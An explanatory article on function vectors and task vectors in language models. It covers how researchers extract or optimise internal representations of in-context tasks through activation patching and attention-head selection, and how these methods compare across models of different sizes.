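# Function vectors and task vectors for in-context learning in language models of different sizes

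## In-context learning and the discovery of task representations

Function vectors and task vectors are internal states of a language model that represent a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Researchers record them while the model processes a prompt with worked examples of the task, then insert them while it processes a prompt without examples. The model then often performs the task as though the examples were there. Two research groups published this result in 2023. Their experiments and later studies cover models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts.

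These vectors reproduce in-context learning (ICL), in which a model infers a task from examples in the prompt and performs it without any change to its weights. For example, a capable model continues the prompt "good → bad, happy → sad, maximum →" with "minimum" because the first two pairs match each word with its opposite, even though the prompt never names the task. If the pairs instead match English words with French ones, the same model translates the last word.

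Some researchers use "in-context learning" (ICL) for a different quantity. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) measured how much a model's prediction error falls from the 50th to the 500th token of a text, which Yin and Steinhardt (2025) call the token-loss difference. Function vectors concern few-shot ICL, which is scored by the share of queries the model answers correctly after a handful of examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt found that parts of a model that matter a great deal for one measure can matter little for the other.

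### The parts of a transformer that matter here

The models in this literature are autoregressive transformers, networks that predict the next token in a text. A token is a word or a piece of one. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) kept only the 2,398 antonym pairs in which each word is a single token, so one prediction shows whether the model has the answer right.

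Inside the model, each token position has a running vector, the hidden state or residual stream, which passes up through a stack of layers. Every layer adds its output to it. For the last token of the prompt, Todd and colleagues write the step as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of a multilayer perceptron (a block that works on each position separately), and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head number $j$ in that layer. An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one: it gives each earlier position a weight and collects a weighted mixture of what those positions hold. One well-known type is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it.

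Each attention head computes its output in a small space, with 64 to 256 dimensions in the models that Yin and Steinhardt studied, and a matrix then projects that output to the full width of the residual stream. Each head therefore contributes a separate term to the sum above. Researchers can average that term over many prompts, remove it, or add it somewhere else.

The model predicts the answer from the final hidden state at the last token position. In the antonym prompt above, the last token is an arrow. In the default template of Todd and colleagues, each example has a line starting with "Q:" and a line starting with "A:", and the prompt ends right after the final "A:", so the last token is a colon. The colon itself has nothing to do with antonyms, so whatever the model uses from the examples and the query has to reach that position through attention heads. This is why Todd and colleagues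 searched among the heads and why both 2023 groups intervened at the last token.

### From correlation to cause: activation patching

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, trained simple linear classifiers to identify which of 14 tasks a prompt demonstrated, given the hidden state of one token. The classifiers succeeded on tokens throughout the prompt. But when the researchers copied those states into a prompt without examples, most did not make the model perform the task, though the state at the colon before the answer generally did. So a successful classifier shows that information about the task is present at a token, but not whether the model uses it there.

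Activation patching closes part of that gap by changing the state and observing the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the first prompt and saves its activations. While the model runs on the second, the experimenter overwrites one activation with the saved one, then checks whether the prediction has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". The experimenter changes nothing else in the second run, so the copied activation must have caused any shift. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the method for non-experts, describes it as three passes, one over each prompt and a third with the copied state in place. Researchers repeat the procedure over many layers, token positions and pairs of prompts.

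For in-context learning, the first prompt contains antonym examples and the second contains only a query. If inserting a hidden state from the first run into the second makes the model give antonyms, that state is enough to induce the task. The 2023 groups differed on whether to overwrite the second run's hidden state or add a vector to it.

The direction of the copying determines what such a result shows. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that copying an activation from a good prompt into a corrupted one tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Neither answer implies the other. If a model needs both components A and B to give the right output, restoring A alone does nothing, but breaking A alone ruins the output. If either component is enough, restoring A alone works, and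 breaking A has no effect because B still carries the signal. Real models contain something like the second arrangement. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" heads that become active when an experimenter disables the head that normally performs the task, and they cite a measurement in which the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect.

They also caution that a state copied from a given layer already reflects everything the lower layers computed from the good prompt. If insertion works at layer 12, the task information is present by layer 12, but an earlier layer may have produced it. Patching results also hold only for the kinds of prompts the experimenter tried.

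### Two prompts for testing a vector

Todd and colleagues tested their vectors mainly in two settings. One is the zero-shot prompt, which contains the query and no examples, so nothing in it indicates whether the expected answer is an opposite, a translation or a plural. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, gave the expected answer to 5.5% of such prompts, averaged over six tasks (antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, French translation, past tenses and plurals). This average includes only queries that GPT-J answers correctly when given ten examples, so the low score results from the prompt not specifying the task, rather than from gaps in the model's vocabulary or facts.

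A shuffled-label prompt keeps the ten examples but reassigns their answers at random, as in "good → sad, happy → small, big → bad", so the pairs no longer show the task. GPT-J still scored 39.1% on these prompts, and Llama 2 70B scored 52.3%, compared with its 8.2% on zero-shot prompts. This is probably because shuffled prompts still show what kind of answer is expected. A list of countries next to the wrong capitals still contains capitals, and Todd and colleagues acknowledge earlier evidence that models can guess some tasks from incorrect labels. A vector therefore has to add less information to a shuffled prompt, which makes the zero-shot prompt the harder and more informative test.

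### The 2023 finding

Todd and colleagues summed the average outputs of a small set of attention heads and called the resulting vector a function vector (FV). Adding it to the last token's hidden state in GPT-J raised zero-shot accuracy on the six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, independently took the last token's whole hidden state at an intermediate layer and used it to replace the corresponding state in a prompt without examples. Their task vector preserved around 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary ICL, while the same models reached only 10–20% with neither examples nor vector. They proposed that the model compresses the examples into one vector, which the later layers apply to the query. The two groups' percentages are not directly comparable because they used different tasks, different scoring methods and mostly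 different models. The tasks were also simple, and Hendel and colleagues left open how the model forms and uses the vector.

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) had already introduced the term "task vector" for a difference between two sets of weights. This vector is computed by fine-tuning a model (training it further) on a task, then subtracting the original weights from the new ones, $\tau = \theta_{\mathrm{ft}} - \theta_{\mathrm{pre}}$. Adding a multiple of $\tau$ to the original weights edits the model itself. For example, subtracting a $\tau$ obtained from toxic text cut the share of GPT-2 Large's outputs that were toxic from 4.8% to 0.8%. Hendel and colleagues knowingly borrowed the term because they saw the motivation as similar.

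The two kinds of vector are quite different, though. A weight-space vector requires fine-tuning, has one entry for every weight, and alters the model's response to every later prompt. Hendel and colleagues' task vector is a by-product of processing one prompt. It has only as many entries as the hidden state, a few thousand in a model of 7 billion parameters, and leaves the weights unchanged. *The Reference Matters* (2026) still uses "task vectors" in the older sense, for differences between fine-tuned and pretrained parameters, so a search for the term will return both uses.

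### The models, and what "the same at every size" could mean

The main comparisons across model sizes use open models from four families, plus GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. The table lists the main models. For the Gemma 3 models, it gives only parameter counts.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Total attention heads |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia 70M | 70 million | 6 | 48 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 6.9 billion | 32 | 1,024 |
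| GPT-J | 6 billion | 28 | 448 |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 44 | 2,816 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 32 | 1,024 |
| Llama 2 13B | 13 billion | 40 | 1,600 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 80 | 5,120 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | – | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | – | – |

Yin and Steinhardt studied smaller models, namely seven Pythia models, four sizes of GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. Hendel and colleagues used Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and first-generation LLaMA models with up to 30 billion.

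Parameter count is only a rough guide to a model's internal layout. Pythia 2.8B and Pythia 6.9B both have 32 layers and 1,024 heads, but the larger model's heads are wider. Pythia 1B has 128 heads, a third as many as the smaller Pythia 410M. In the Gemma 3 family, the nominal size also includes parts outside the stack of layers. Based on the counts in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the image encoder and the token embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors) make up about a quarter of the 4B model and about 7% of the 27B model. GPT-J was trained on 402 billion tokens and every Llama 2 model on 2 trillion, so a difference between GPT-J and Llama 2 70B may owe as much to training as to size. Comparisons within one family are safer.

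The vector could be constant across these models in the sense that it has the same location in each. Todd and colleagues inserted their vectors at layer 9 of GPT-J and layer 26 of Llama 2 70B, both at a relative depth (layer number divided by number of layers) of about 0.32. But the layers that contain the important heads may differ from the layers where insertion works, so location requires two measurements.

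It could also mean that the same share of heads carries the task. This is very different from a constant number of heads, because ten heads are about a fifth of all the heads in Pythia 70M but 0.2% of those in Llama 2 70B. Todd and colleagues used more heads in larger models, roughly in proportion to the total, but they chose that share in advance, so it isn't evidence of how many heads a model needs.

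A third possibility is that inserting the vector restores the task equally well at every model size. Raw accuracy can rise with size even if the vector captures no more of what the model can do, because larger models tend to be better at the tasks to begin with. To account for this, Todd and colleagues count only queries that the model solves with ten examples. Hendel and colleagues report the accuracy of ordinary ICL alongside that of their own method, and Li and colleagues divide accuracy with the vector by accuracy with the examples.

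Finally, the heads that produce the vector could be equally important at every model size, meaning that disabling them would reduce ICL by as much in a large model as in a small one. Successfully inserting the vector does not test whether the heads are necessary. A function vector might restore a task in both a small model and a large one even if only the large model depends on those heads in ordinary use. Yin and Steinhardt did find that the heads that produce function vectors become more important for few-shot accuracy, relative to induction heads, as models grow.

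## Building a function vector from attention heads

Todd and colleagues first tried a simpler vector. For each task, they averaged GPT-J's entire hidden state at the last token over many prompts with worked examples, then added this layer average at the same position in a zero-shot prompt. When they added the antonym average at layer 12, GPT-J gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time. So the hidden state contains something that can make the model perform the task, but it also contains everything else the model has computed at that position. To get a stronger vector, they used only the outputs of the attention heads with the largest measured effect on the answer.

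### Scoring the heads

For each task $t$, they ran the model on 100 prompts with ten correct examples each, using only prompts that the model answers correctly, and recorded every head's output at the last token. The average output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ is

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

where $P_t$ is the set of prompts. A head's output on any one prompt depends partly on the words in it. The examples and the query change from prompt to prompt, so averaging removes most of what is particular to one prompt and keeps what they all have in common. That includes the task, but also the format.

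Next, the experimenters run a shuffled-label prompt $\tilde p$ and note the probability the model gives to the correct answer $y$. Then they run the same prompt again and overwrite the output of a single head at the last token with that head's average from the good prompts. The rise in probability is the head's causal indirect effect on that prompt:

$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

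Here $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the model's probability for $y$, and $:=$ marks the replacement. The method patches activations in the restoring direction, so it tests sufficiency, not necessity.

The average indirect effect (AIE) is the mean of this quantity over the $n_t$ shuffled prompts of each task $t$, written $\tilde p_{t,1}$ to $\tilde p_{t,n_t}$, and then over all $T$ tasks:

$$\mathrm{AIE}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( \frac{1}{n_t} \sum_{i=1}^{n_t} \mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p_{t,i}) \right)$$

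For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues used 18 tasks and 25 shuffled prompts per task. They left out any task on which GPT-J, given ten examples, did no better than always giving the most common answer. Testing all 448 heads on every prompt took 201,600 patched runs. The highest AIE of any head was about 0.053, so patching the most influential head alone raised the correct answer's probability by only about five percentage points.

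### From ranked heads to one vector

The heads with the highest AIE form a set $\mathcal A$, which has ten members in GPT-J. The function vector for a task is the sum of their average outputs on that task:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal A} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

Because the AIE averages over tasks, the model has one set of heads for all of them. The antonym vector and the French vector come from the same ten heads and differ only in the averages that go into the sum. To use a vector, the experimenters add it to the last token's hidden state after some layer $\ell$,

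$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + v_t$$

and let the remaining layers run as usual. They chose a layer about a third of the way up, layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J, because it worked well in practice.

It isn't obvious that this should work, because the ten heads are in different layers. One is in layer 24, so adding the sum at layer 9 introduces that head's output much earlier than normal. Todd and colleagues justify this by noting that all heads write to the same residual stream, and they cite earlier evidence that swapping neighbouring layers changes little. They also tried adding each head's average at its own layer. On zero-shot prompts, this did about as well as the single vector for most of the six main tasks, but worse for French and better for past tenses. On shuffled-label prompts, the two methods matched on all six.

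An antonym example in GPT-J shows the whole procedure. The probabilities in it are illustrative, not measured.

1. The researchers run 100 antonym prompts and average the output of head 10 in layer 12, which is one of the ten heads in the real set.
2. On a shuffled prompt that ends with the query "maximum", GPT-J gives "minimum" a probability of 0.20. With the head's average in place the probability is 0.26, an effect of 0.06. On another prompt, with the query "happy", the probability of "sad" goes from 0.30 to 0.32, an effect of 0.02.
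3. Suppose the effect averages 0.04 over all 25 antonym prompts and 0.03 over the other 17 tasks. The head's AIE is then $(0.04 + 17 \times 0.03)/18 \approx 0.031$.
4. The researchers score the other 447 heads in the same way, keep the ten highest and add up their ten antonym averages.
5. GPT-J now processes only the query "maximum" and the "A:" that follows it. After layer 9 the researchers add the vector to the hidden state of the final colon, and the model's most probable next token counts as its answer.

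In the real experiment, that token was the right one for 48.2% of antonym queries.

### What the vector does in GPT-J

Averaged over the six main tasks, the function vector did better than the layer average in both test settings.

| GPT-J, six tasks | Shuffled-label accuracy | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| No vector | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| Layer average added | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| Function vector added | 90.8% | 57.5% |

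The layer average looks competitive on shuffled-label prompts, but on zero-shot prompts it adds only four points, compared with 52 for the function vector. This is probably because the layer average is a complete hidden state, so adding it duplicates whatever all prompts of that format have in common. The choice of layer may also explain some of the gap. The function vectors were added at layer 9, whereas the layer average had reached 24.3% on antonyms at layer 12, which was still well below the function vector.

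The 57.5% is an average over tasks with very different accuracies. In a separate experiment, where the six tasks averaged about 52%, Todd and colleagues report zero-shot accuracies of 83.2% for capital cities, 70.5% for capitalisation, 48.2% for antonyms, 47.0% for plurals, 44.7% for English-French translation and 19.7% for past tenses. On 34 further tasks, the function vector averaged 46.1% on zero-shot prompts and 80.4% on shuffled ones, so the six main tasks are somewhat easier than the rest.

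The scoring is strict in that only the most probable token counts. For the query "advertisement", the dataset expects "publicité". The French vector also raised the probability of tokens that begin "annonce", also a correct translation, but "annonce" would have counted as an error.

### The filter on correct queries

The six-task accuracies above all exclude queries that GPT-J gets wrong with ten examples. Todd and colleagues describe the result as the proportion of the model's task performance that the vector encodes. A score of 100% would mean that the vector works on every query GPT-J gets right with ten examples, even if GPT-J gets other queries wrong.

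Suppose a model given ten examples answers 60 of 100 queries correctly. With the vector and no examples, it correctly answers 30 of those 60 and 2 of the other 40. The filtered score is 50%, but the model has answered only 32% of all queries correctly. The filter raises the percentage most on tasks the model does badly, and hardly at all on tasks where ordinary ICL is nearly perfect. It also excludes any query that the model answers correctly with the vector but not with the examples.

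The filter had little effect on GPT-J's figures. When Todd and colleagues repeated the zero-shot test on all queries, they found very similar accuracies, with slight drops on a few tasks. The filter matters more when comparing models, because each model has its own list of queries it can solve. A weak model's list tends to contain mainly the easier queries, so the model can score the same percentage as a strong one while solving fewer queries.

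### Other templates and ordinary sentences

To test whether a function vector represents more than "an antonym follows 'A:'", Todd and colleagues added vectors extracted from the question-and-answer format to prompts in 20 other formats, such as "Input: … Output: …" or "x: … f(x): …". Average zero-shot accuracy over the six tasks rose from 6.2% to 40.0%, and shuffled-label accuracy rose from 32.3% to 76.2%.

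They consider these results similar to those with the original format, though more variable. That seems a little generous for the zero-shot case, where accuracy is 17.5 points lower and the standard deviation is 16.7 points. Most of the effect carries over to a new format, but some of it depends on the format the vector came from.

The tests in ordinary sentences used no example format. The researchers put a word into the opening of a sentence, added the antonym vector, and let GPT-J generate five more tokens.

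| Sentence opening | GPT-J alone | With the antonym vector |
|---|---:|---:|
| The word "x", means | 1.5% | 55.2% |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 0.3% | 67.7% |
| When I think of x, I usually | 0.0% | 61.1% |
| While reading a book, I came across the word "x" … it means | 2.7% | 46.0% |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4% | 52.7% |

The last line is the most striking, because a synonym would naturally complete the sentence. When the word was "injure", GPT-J with the vector completed it with "heal", an antonym.

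These percentages are about as high as the 48.2% for zero-shot antonym prompts, but the test is easier because an answer counts if it appears anywhere in the five tokens, and the researchers added the vector at every new token, not just once. The repeated addition probably also explains why, with the French vector, GPT-J sometimes translated the requested word and then continued the rest of the sentence in French. Todd and colleagues take this as a sign that the vector captures more than the word-translation task it came from, but it could equally result from pushing every later token towards French.

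For the other tasks, the wording of the sentence mattered more. Across the same five openings, accuracy ranged from 76% to 98% for capitalisation, 36% to 83% for plurals, 16% to 67% for past tenses and 19% to 51% for French. All four scored lowest on "When I think of x, I usually", the only opening that does not refer to x as a word. Antonyms did well there, perhaps because an opposite is a more natural way to finish that sentence than a past tense. So the vector makes the model much more likely to perform a task in ordinary text, but the surrounding words still affect whether it does.

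### Other ways to choose the heads

Later studies have reused this method with small changes. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) applies it to a model that takes images, with relations between objects as the tasks, and picks a separate set of heads for each relation. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) keeps the top ten heads in GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, but scores each head by its effect on zero-shot prompts instead of shuffled-label ones. A head that supplies only the expected kind of answer gains little on a shuffled-label prompt but could score well on a zero-shot one.

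The number of patched runs is the main practical drawback of the AIE. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) avoids most of them with a method called attribution patching. For each corrupted prompt, it computes the gradient of the correct answer's probability with respect to each head's output, meaning how fast the probability changes as that output changes. It then multiplies the gradient by the change that patching would have made:

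$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) \approx \nabla_{a_{\ell j}} f(\tilde p)[y] \cdot \left(\bar a_{\ell j} - a_{\ell j}(\tilde p)\right)$$

One gradient computation gives an estimate for every head. The estimate is exact only if the probability changes linearly as the head's output moves from its old value to the average, so it is least reliable for large changes.

Even with a faster calculation, the AIE tests heads one at a time, so two heads that work only in combination may both get low scores. Choosing the highest scores also leaves out heads that push the model away from the right answer. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) looks for heads that push in either direction. It first screens them by direct logit attribution, which measures how far a head's output points towards the correct label and away from the wrong one. The ranking ignores the sign, so heads that favour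 the wrong label can also be selected. Further interventions then test whether each head supports or suppresses the answer.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compares the AIE ranking with one based on how similar a head's outputs remain for the same concept when the prompt format changes. The top 20 heads on each list had almost no overlap, although both sets were in similar layers. Copying activations from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice ones again identified the AIE heads and not the others. A high AIE therefore does not imply that a head represents the task in the same way across prompt formats.

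### Ranking heads by their departure from an expected output

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) makes a larger change to the method. It chooses heads by measuring how far each head's output on task prompts departs from what it would normally be at the same token, without using the model's answers.

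To find the normal output, they run the model on ordinary web text, about two million tokens in the case of Gemma-2-2B, a model with 208 heads. For each head they record how much attention a colon gives, on average, to each entry $u$ in the vocabulary, written $P_{\ell j}(u)$, and what the head reads from such tokens on average, $\mu_{\ell j}(u)$. The expected output at a colon is then

$$\hat a_{\ell j} = \sum_u P_{\ell j}(u)\, \mu_{\ell j}(u)$$

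and the head's mean-field deviation on a task is the difference between its task average and this expectation:

$$r^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} - \hat a_{\ell j}$$

"Mean field" is a physics term for replacing many varying interactions with their average. Adler and colleagues keep the ten heads with the longest $r$ and build the vector by summing the deviations instead of the plain averages.

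This method needs no shuffled prompts and only one run per task prompt, whereas computing the AIE in GPT-J takes 448 patched runs for every shuffled prompt. It also requires a run over web text, but only once per model. However, a large deviation shows only that a head is doing something unusual on these prompts. Someone still has to insert the vector to find out whether the head's output affects the answer.

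In GPT-J the two methods performed about equally well. As a check, Adler and colleagues ran their own version of the AIE on single tasks and recovered seven or eight of the ten heads that Todd and colleagues found by averaging over many tasks. Ranking by deviation recovered seven of the ten for antonyms, five for capitals and four for past tenses. Vectors built from the original ten heads with plain averages scored 86%, 76% and 100% on these tasks when inserted into zero-shot prompts, and vectors from the deviation method scored 85%, 77% and 97%. Ten random heads scored 0–1%. These scores are not comparable with the 48.2% for antonyms above, because the word lists were much smaller and the researchers doubled the strength of the vectors. For GPT-J they also estimated the expected output more simply, as each head's average output at 241 colons in web text.

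In Gemma-2-2B, by contrast, the two rankings agreed on only two or three heads out of ten on each of six tasks, and heads from earlier layers ranked higher by deviation. Adler and colleagues tested both sets of heads with both ways of building the vector, on 120 held-out queries per task.

| Zero-shot accuracy, Gemma-2-2B | AIE heads, plain averages | AIE heads, deviations | Deviation heads, plain averages | Deviation heads, deviations |
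|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Antonym | 57% | 82% | 79% | 76% |
| Country to capital | 91% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| Past tense | 47% | 87% | 96% | 93% |
| Country to language | 27% | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Country to currency | 7% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| English to French | 0% | 10% | 38% | 26% |

Adler and colleagues describe the accuracy of the two methods as comparable. On average it is, with the original recipe (first column) at 38% over the six tasks and the full deviation method (last column) at 39%. But results on individual tasks differ widely. The deviation heads fail almost completely on capitals and currencies, while the AIE heads are much worse at French. Adding each head's vector at its own layer raised accuracy by about 13 points on average, but the AIE heads still did better on capitals and currencies, and the deviation heads on French.

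The reason for this split is unclear. Adler and colleagues suggest that the AIE is a noisier measure on tasks where the model can guess the answer despite the shuffled labels, because patching then has less room to raise the answer's probability. On their antonym prompts, the correct answer already had a probability of 0.35, compared with 0.04 for French. But the AIE heads did worst on French, so guessing can't be the whole explanation.

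Combining the two methods gave the clearest gain. With the AIE heads, replacing plain averages with deviations improved five tasks, left capitals unchanged and raised the overall average from 38% to 58%. With the deviation heads, the same change lowered the average slightly, from 42% to 39%. A plain average includes the head's usual output at a colon as well as its response to the task, and subtracting the usual output seems to help when the heads are the right ones. At least in Gemma-2-2B, the usual output was more useful for refining the vector than for finding the heads.

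## Taking the task vector from the hidden state

Hendel and colleagues did not search for important heads. They used the last token's whole hidden state to test whether ICL consists of two separable steps, extracting a rule from the examples and then applying it to the query. In symbols, the claim is

$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \mathcal{A}(S))$$

where $T$ is the model, $S$ the examples and $x$ the query. $\mathcal A$ turns the examples into a vector $\theta$ that does not depend on the query, and $f$ computes the answer from $\theta$ and the query, without access to the examples.

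A transformer doesn't have to compress the examples into a vector and then apply it to the query, because the last token can attend to both the examples and the query at every layer. A model could, for instance, find the example most similar to the query and adapt that example's answer, in which case no vector computed in advance could replace the examples.

### Splitting the forward pass

Hendel and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a capable model completes with "Yellow". They take $\mathcal A$ to be the first $L$ layers at the final arrow and $f$ to be the layers above. The two parts are not separate in an ordinary run, because the arrow's state after layer $L$ may already encode "Corn", or even "Yellow", and the layers above $L$ can still attend to "Apple" and "Lime".

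To keep the real query out of the vector, the researchers replace it with a dummy. They run "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" and save the state of the final arrow after layer $L$. This is $\theta$. Then they run a second prompt that contains only "Corn →", so that the upper layers have no examples to attend to. After layer $L$ they overwrite the arrow's state with $\theta$ and let the remaining layers run. If the model now predicts "Yellow", the rule must have come from $\theta$ and the corn from the prompt. (Colours serve only as an illustration. The 18 tasks in the experiments include translation, verb forms, capital cities and operations on letters.)

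The dummy query ensures that any query information in the vector is wrong. The saved state still contains information about plums and, in a high enough layer, probably the answer "Purple". At the last layer, the overwritten state alone determines the prediction, so the model would give the plum's colour whatever the real query was. In the lowest layers, the state at the arrow does not yet contain the task information from the examples. Insertion can therefore work only in the layers between, and Hendel and colleagues chose $L$ by measuring accuracy on a development set. They also tried blocking attention to the query instead of replacing it, but this performed poorly.

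Overall, the vector achieved 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary ICL, but results varied widely between tasks. In GPT-J, it matched ICL at naming a person's native language (both 82%) and beat it at giving the next letter of the alphabet (100% against 86%). With the vector, GPT-J turned lowercase letters into capitals 94% of the time but capitals into lowercase only 46% of the time, although it does both perfectly from examples. On antonyms, the vector scored 68%, compared with 78% for ICL, but GPT-J got 43% right with neither examples nor vector, so the vector added only 25 percentage points.

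### Does the vector change with the examples?

If $\theta$ represents the task, different examples of the same task should produce similar vectors. Hendel and colleagues generated 50 vectors for each task in LLaMA 7B, each from a different set of examples and a different dummy query. They plotted the vectors with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points on a plane while keeping close neighbours together. Each task formed its own cluster, and tasks of the same category, such as translation, lay near each other.

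A t-SNE plot can exaggerate the gaps between groups, so the measured distances are better evidence. They also show that vectors for the same task are closer together than vectors for different tasks, so the choice of examples and dummy query affects the vector less than the task does. But the clusters, like a successful classifier, do not show that the model uses whatever separates them. The words in the prompts could be enough to separate the states, since prompts for translating French are full of French words and prompts about capitals are full of country names.

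Another check was to project $\theta$ onto the vocabulary, which means treating it as a final hidden state and listing the tokens it favours. In LLaMA 13B, the list for French-to-English translation included "English" and "translate", neither of which appeared in the prompt. It also included "Mason" and "Santi". GPT-J's list for capitals was mostly place names such as London, Paris and Berlin, which are possible answers rather than descriptions of the task. For French-to-English in Pythia 12B, the top tokens were mainly single letters and common words like "the". In some models the top tokens hint at the task, but a vector can work well even when they don't.

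### When the examples and the vector disagree

The main experiment removes the examples from the second prompt, so it doesn't test whether the upper layers would use them if they were there. To test this, Hendel and colleagues left the examples of one task in the prompt and inserted the vector of another task that takes the same kind of input.

| Task in the examples | Task of the inserted vector | Accuracy on the examples' task, no insertion | Accuracy on the vector's task, after insertion |
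|---|---|---:|---:|
| Next letter | Letter to uppercase | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Verb to past tense | Verb to gerund | 0.96 | 0.95 |

With past-tense examples in the prompt, the model still gave the gerund ("going" for "go") 95% of the time. Overwriting the hidden state at the arrow removes the past-tense task from that state, but the upper layers could in principle recover the task by attending to the examples again. Mostly they did not do this, or did not do it strongly enough to change the answer. This is good evidence that the upper layers depend mainly on the state at the last token.

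The conflict test is weaker evidence that the vector carries the whole task, because the conflicting examples probably help. Past-tense examples still show that the answer is a form of the query verb, much as shuffled labels still show what kind of answer to expect. Without any examples, the gerund vector scored between 0.74 and 0.96 in the seven models Hendel and colleagues tested, so the conflict test's 0.95 is near the top of that range. They do not name the model used for the conflict test, so the scores can't be compared directly.

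The list result of 0.78 may partly reflect a default response, because the seven models returned the first item of a list between 30% and 96% of the time with neither examples nor vector. Hendel and colleagues also don't report how often the model followed the visible examples instead of the vector, so the remaining 22% could be those cases or other errors.

### Heads or the whole state

The two 2023 methods differ in almost every choice.

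| | Function vector | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Outputs of selected heads in several layers | Whole hidden state after one layer |
| Prompts per vector | 100, averaged | One, with a dummy query |
| Insertion | Added to the existing state | Overwrites the existing state |
| Selection | Heads by AIE, layer about a third of the way up | Layer by accuracy on a development set |
| Possible accidental content | Prompt format, the heads' usual output at a colon | Prompt format, the dummy query, the particular examples, anything else the lower layers wrote |

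Adding and overwriting are more closely related than they look. Overwriting a state $h$ with $\theta$ is the same as adding the difference between them:

$$h + (\theta - h) = \theta$$

Overwriting $h$ with $\theta$ is equivalent to adding $\theta - h$, which changes with every query because it cancels the information about the query already stored at the arrow. The upper layers then have to retrieve "corn" again from its own token. A function vector is added to $h$ without replacing it, so the model keeps that information.

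Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026) compared the two kinds of vector in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, using eight text-classification datasets, such as film reviews and news topics. Neither 2023 paper made this comparison. The ICL column shows accuracy with up to 30 examples in the prompt.

| Model | No vector | Function vector | Task vector | ICL |
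|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B | 60.4% | 61.5% | 65.8% | 75.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.2% | 60.0% | 69.4% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 66.8% | 70.8% | 82.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.2% | 58.9% | 68.9% | 84.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 69.7% | 71.3% | 75.5% | 85.8% |

The task vector scored highest in all five models, by 4 to 10 points. The function vector hardly helped, probably for two reasons. First, the prompts already ended in words like "Sentiment:", and Kwon and colleagues had the model choose only among the dataset's labels, so a vector could not improve the score by conveying what kind of answer was wanted. Second, they used ten heads in every model, whereas Todd and colleagues used more heads in larger models.

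The table also shows how much the baseline matters. The task vectors reached 81–88% of ICL accuracy, almost exactly the range Hendel and colleagues reported. But these models score around 60% without examples, compared with 10–20% in Hendel's experiments, so the task vectors recovered only 35–43% of the improvement that examples bring.

Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, compared function vectors with in-context vectors, which come from differences between a model's activations on contrasting examples, such as a toxic sentence and a polite one. The experimenter adds in-context vectors at every layer and can adjust their strength. In Llama 2-Chat 7B, function vectors were more accurate on all the precise tasks, which included antonyms, synonyms and capitals. In-context vectors were better at removing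 toxicity and at turning negative sentiment positive. On the sentiment task, the function vector shifted the model's output in the wrong direction.

Brumley and colleagues tuned the strength of the in-context vectors for each task but did not tune the function vectors, so the advantage of function vectors on precise tasks is the more reliable of the two findings. Moving the function vector from a third of the way up the model to the middle layer improved performance on the two behavioural tasks by about 10%, and adding it at two middle layers improved performance by up to 21%. They concluded that neither method could replace ICL in general. That was fair for the extracted vectors of 2024, but later researchers obtained much stronger vectors by optimising them.

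### Optimising the vector instead of extracting it

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, keep the model's weights fixed and train the vector itself. They add $\theta$ to a hidden state in a zero-shot prompt and adjust it by gradient descent to minimise

$$-\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

averaged over training queries $x$ with known answers $y$. The loss falls as the model gives the correct answer a higher probability.

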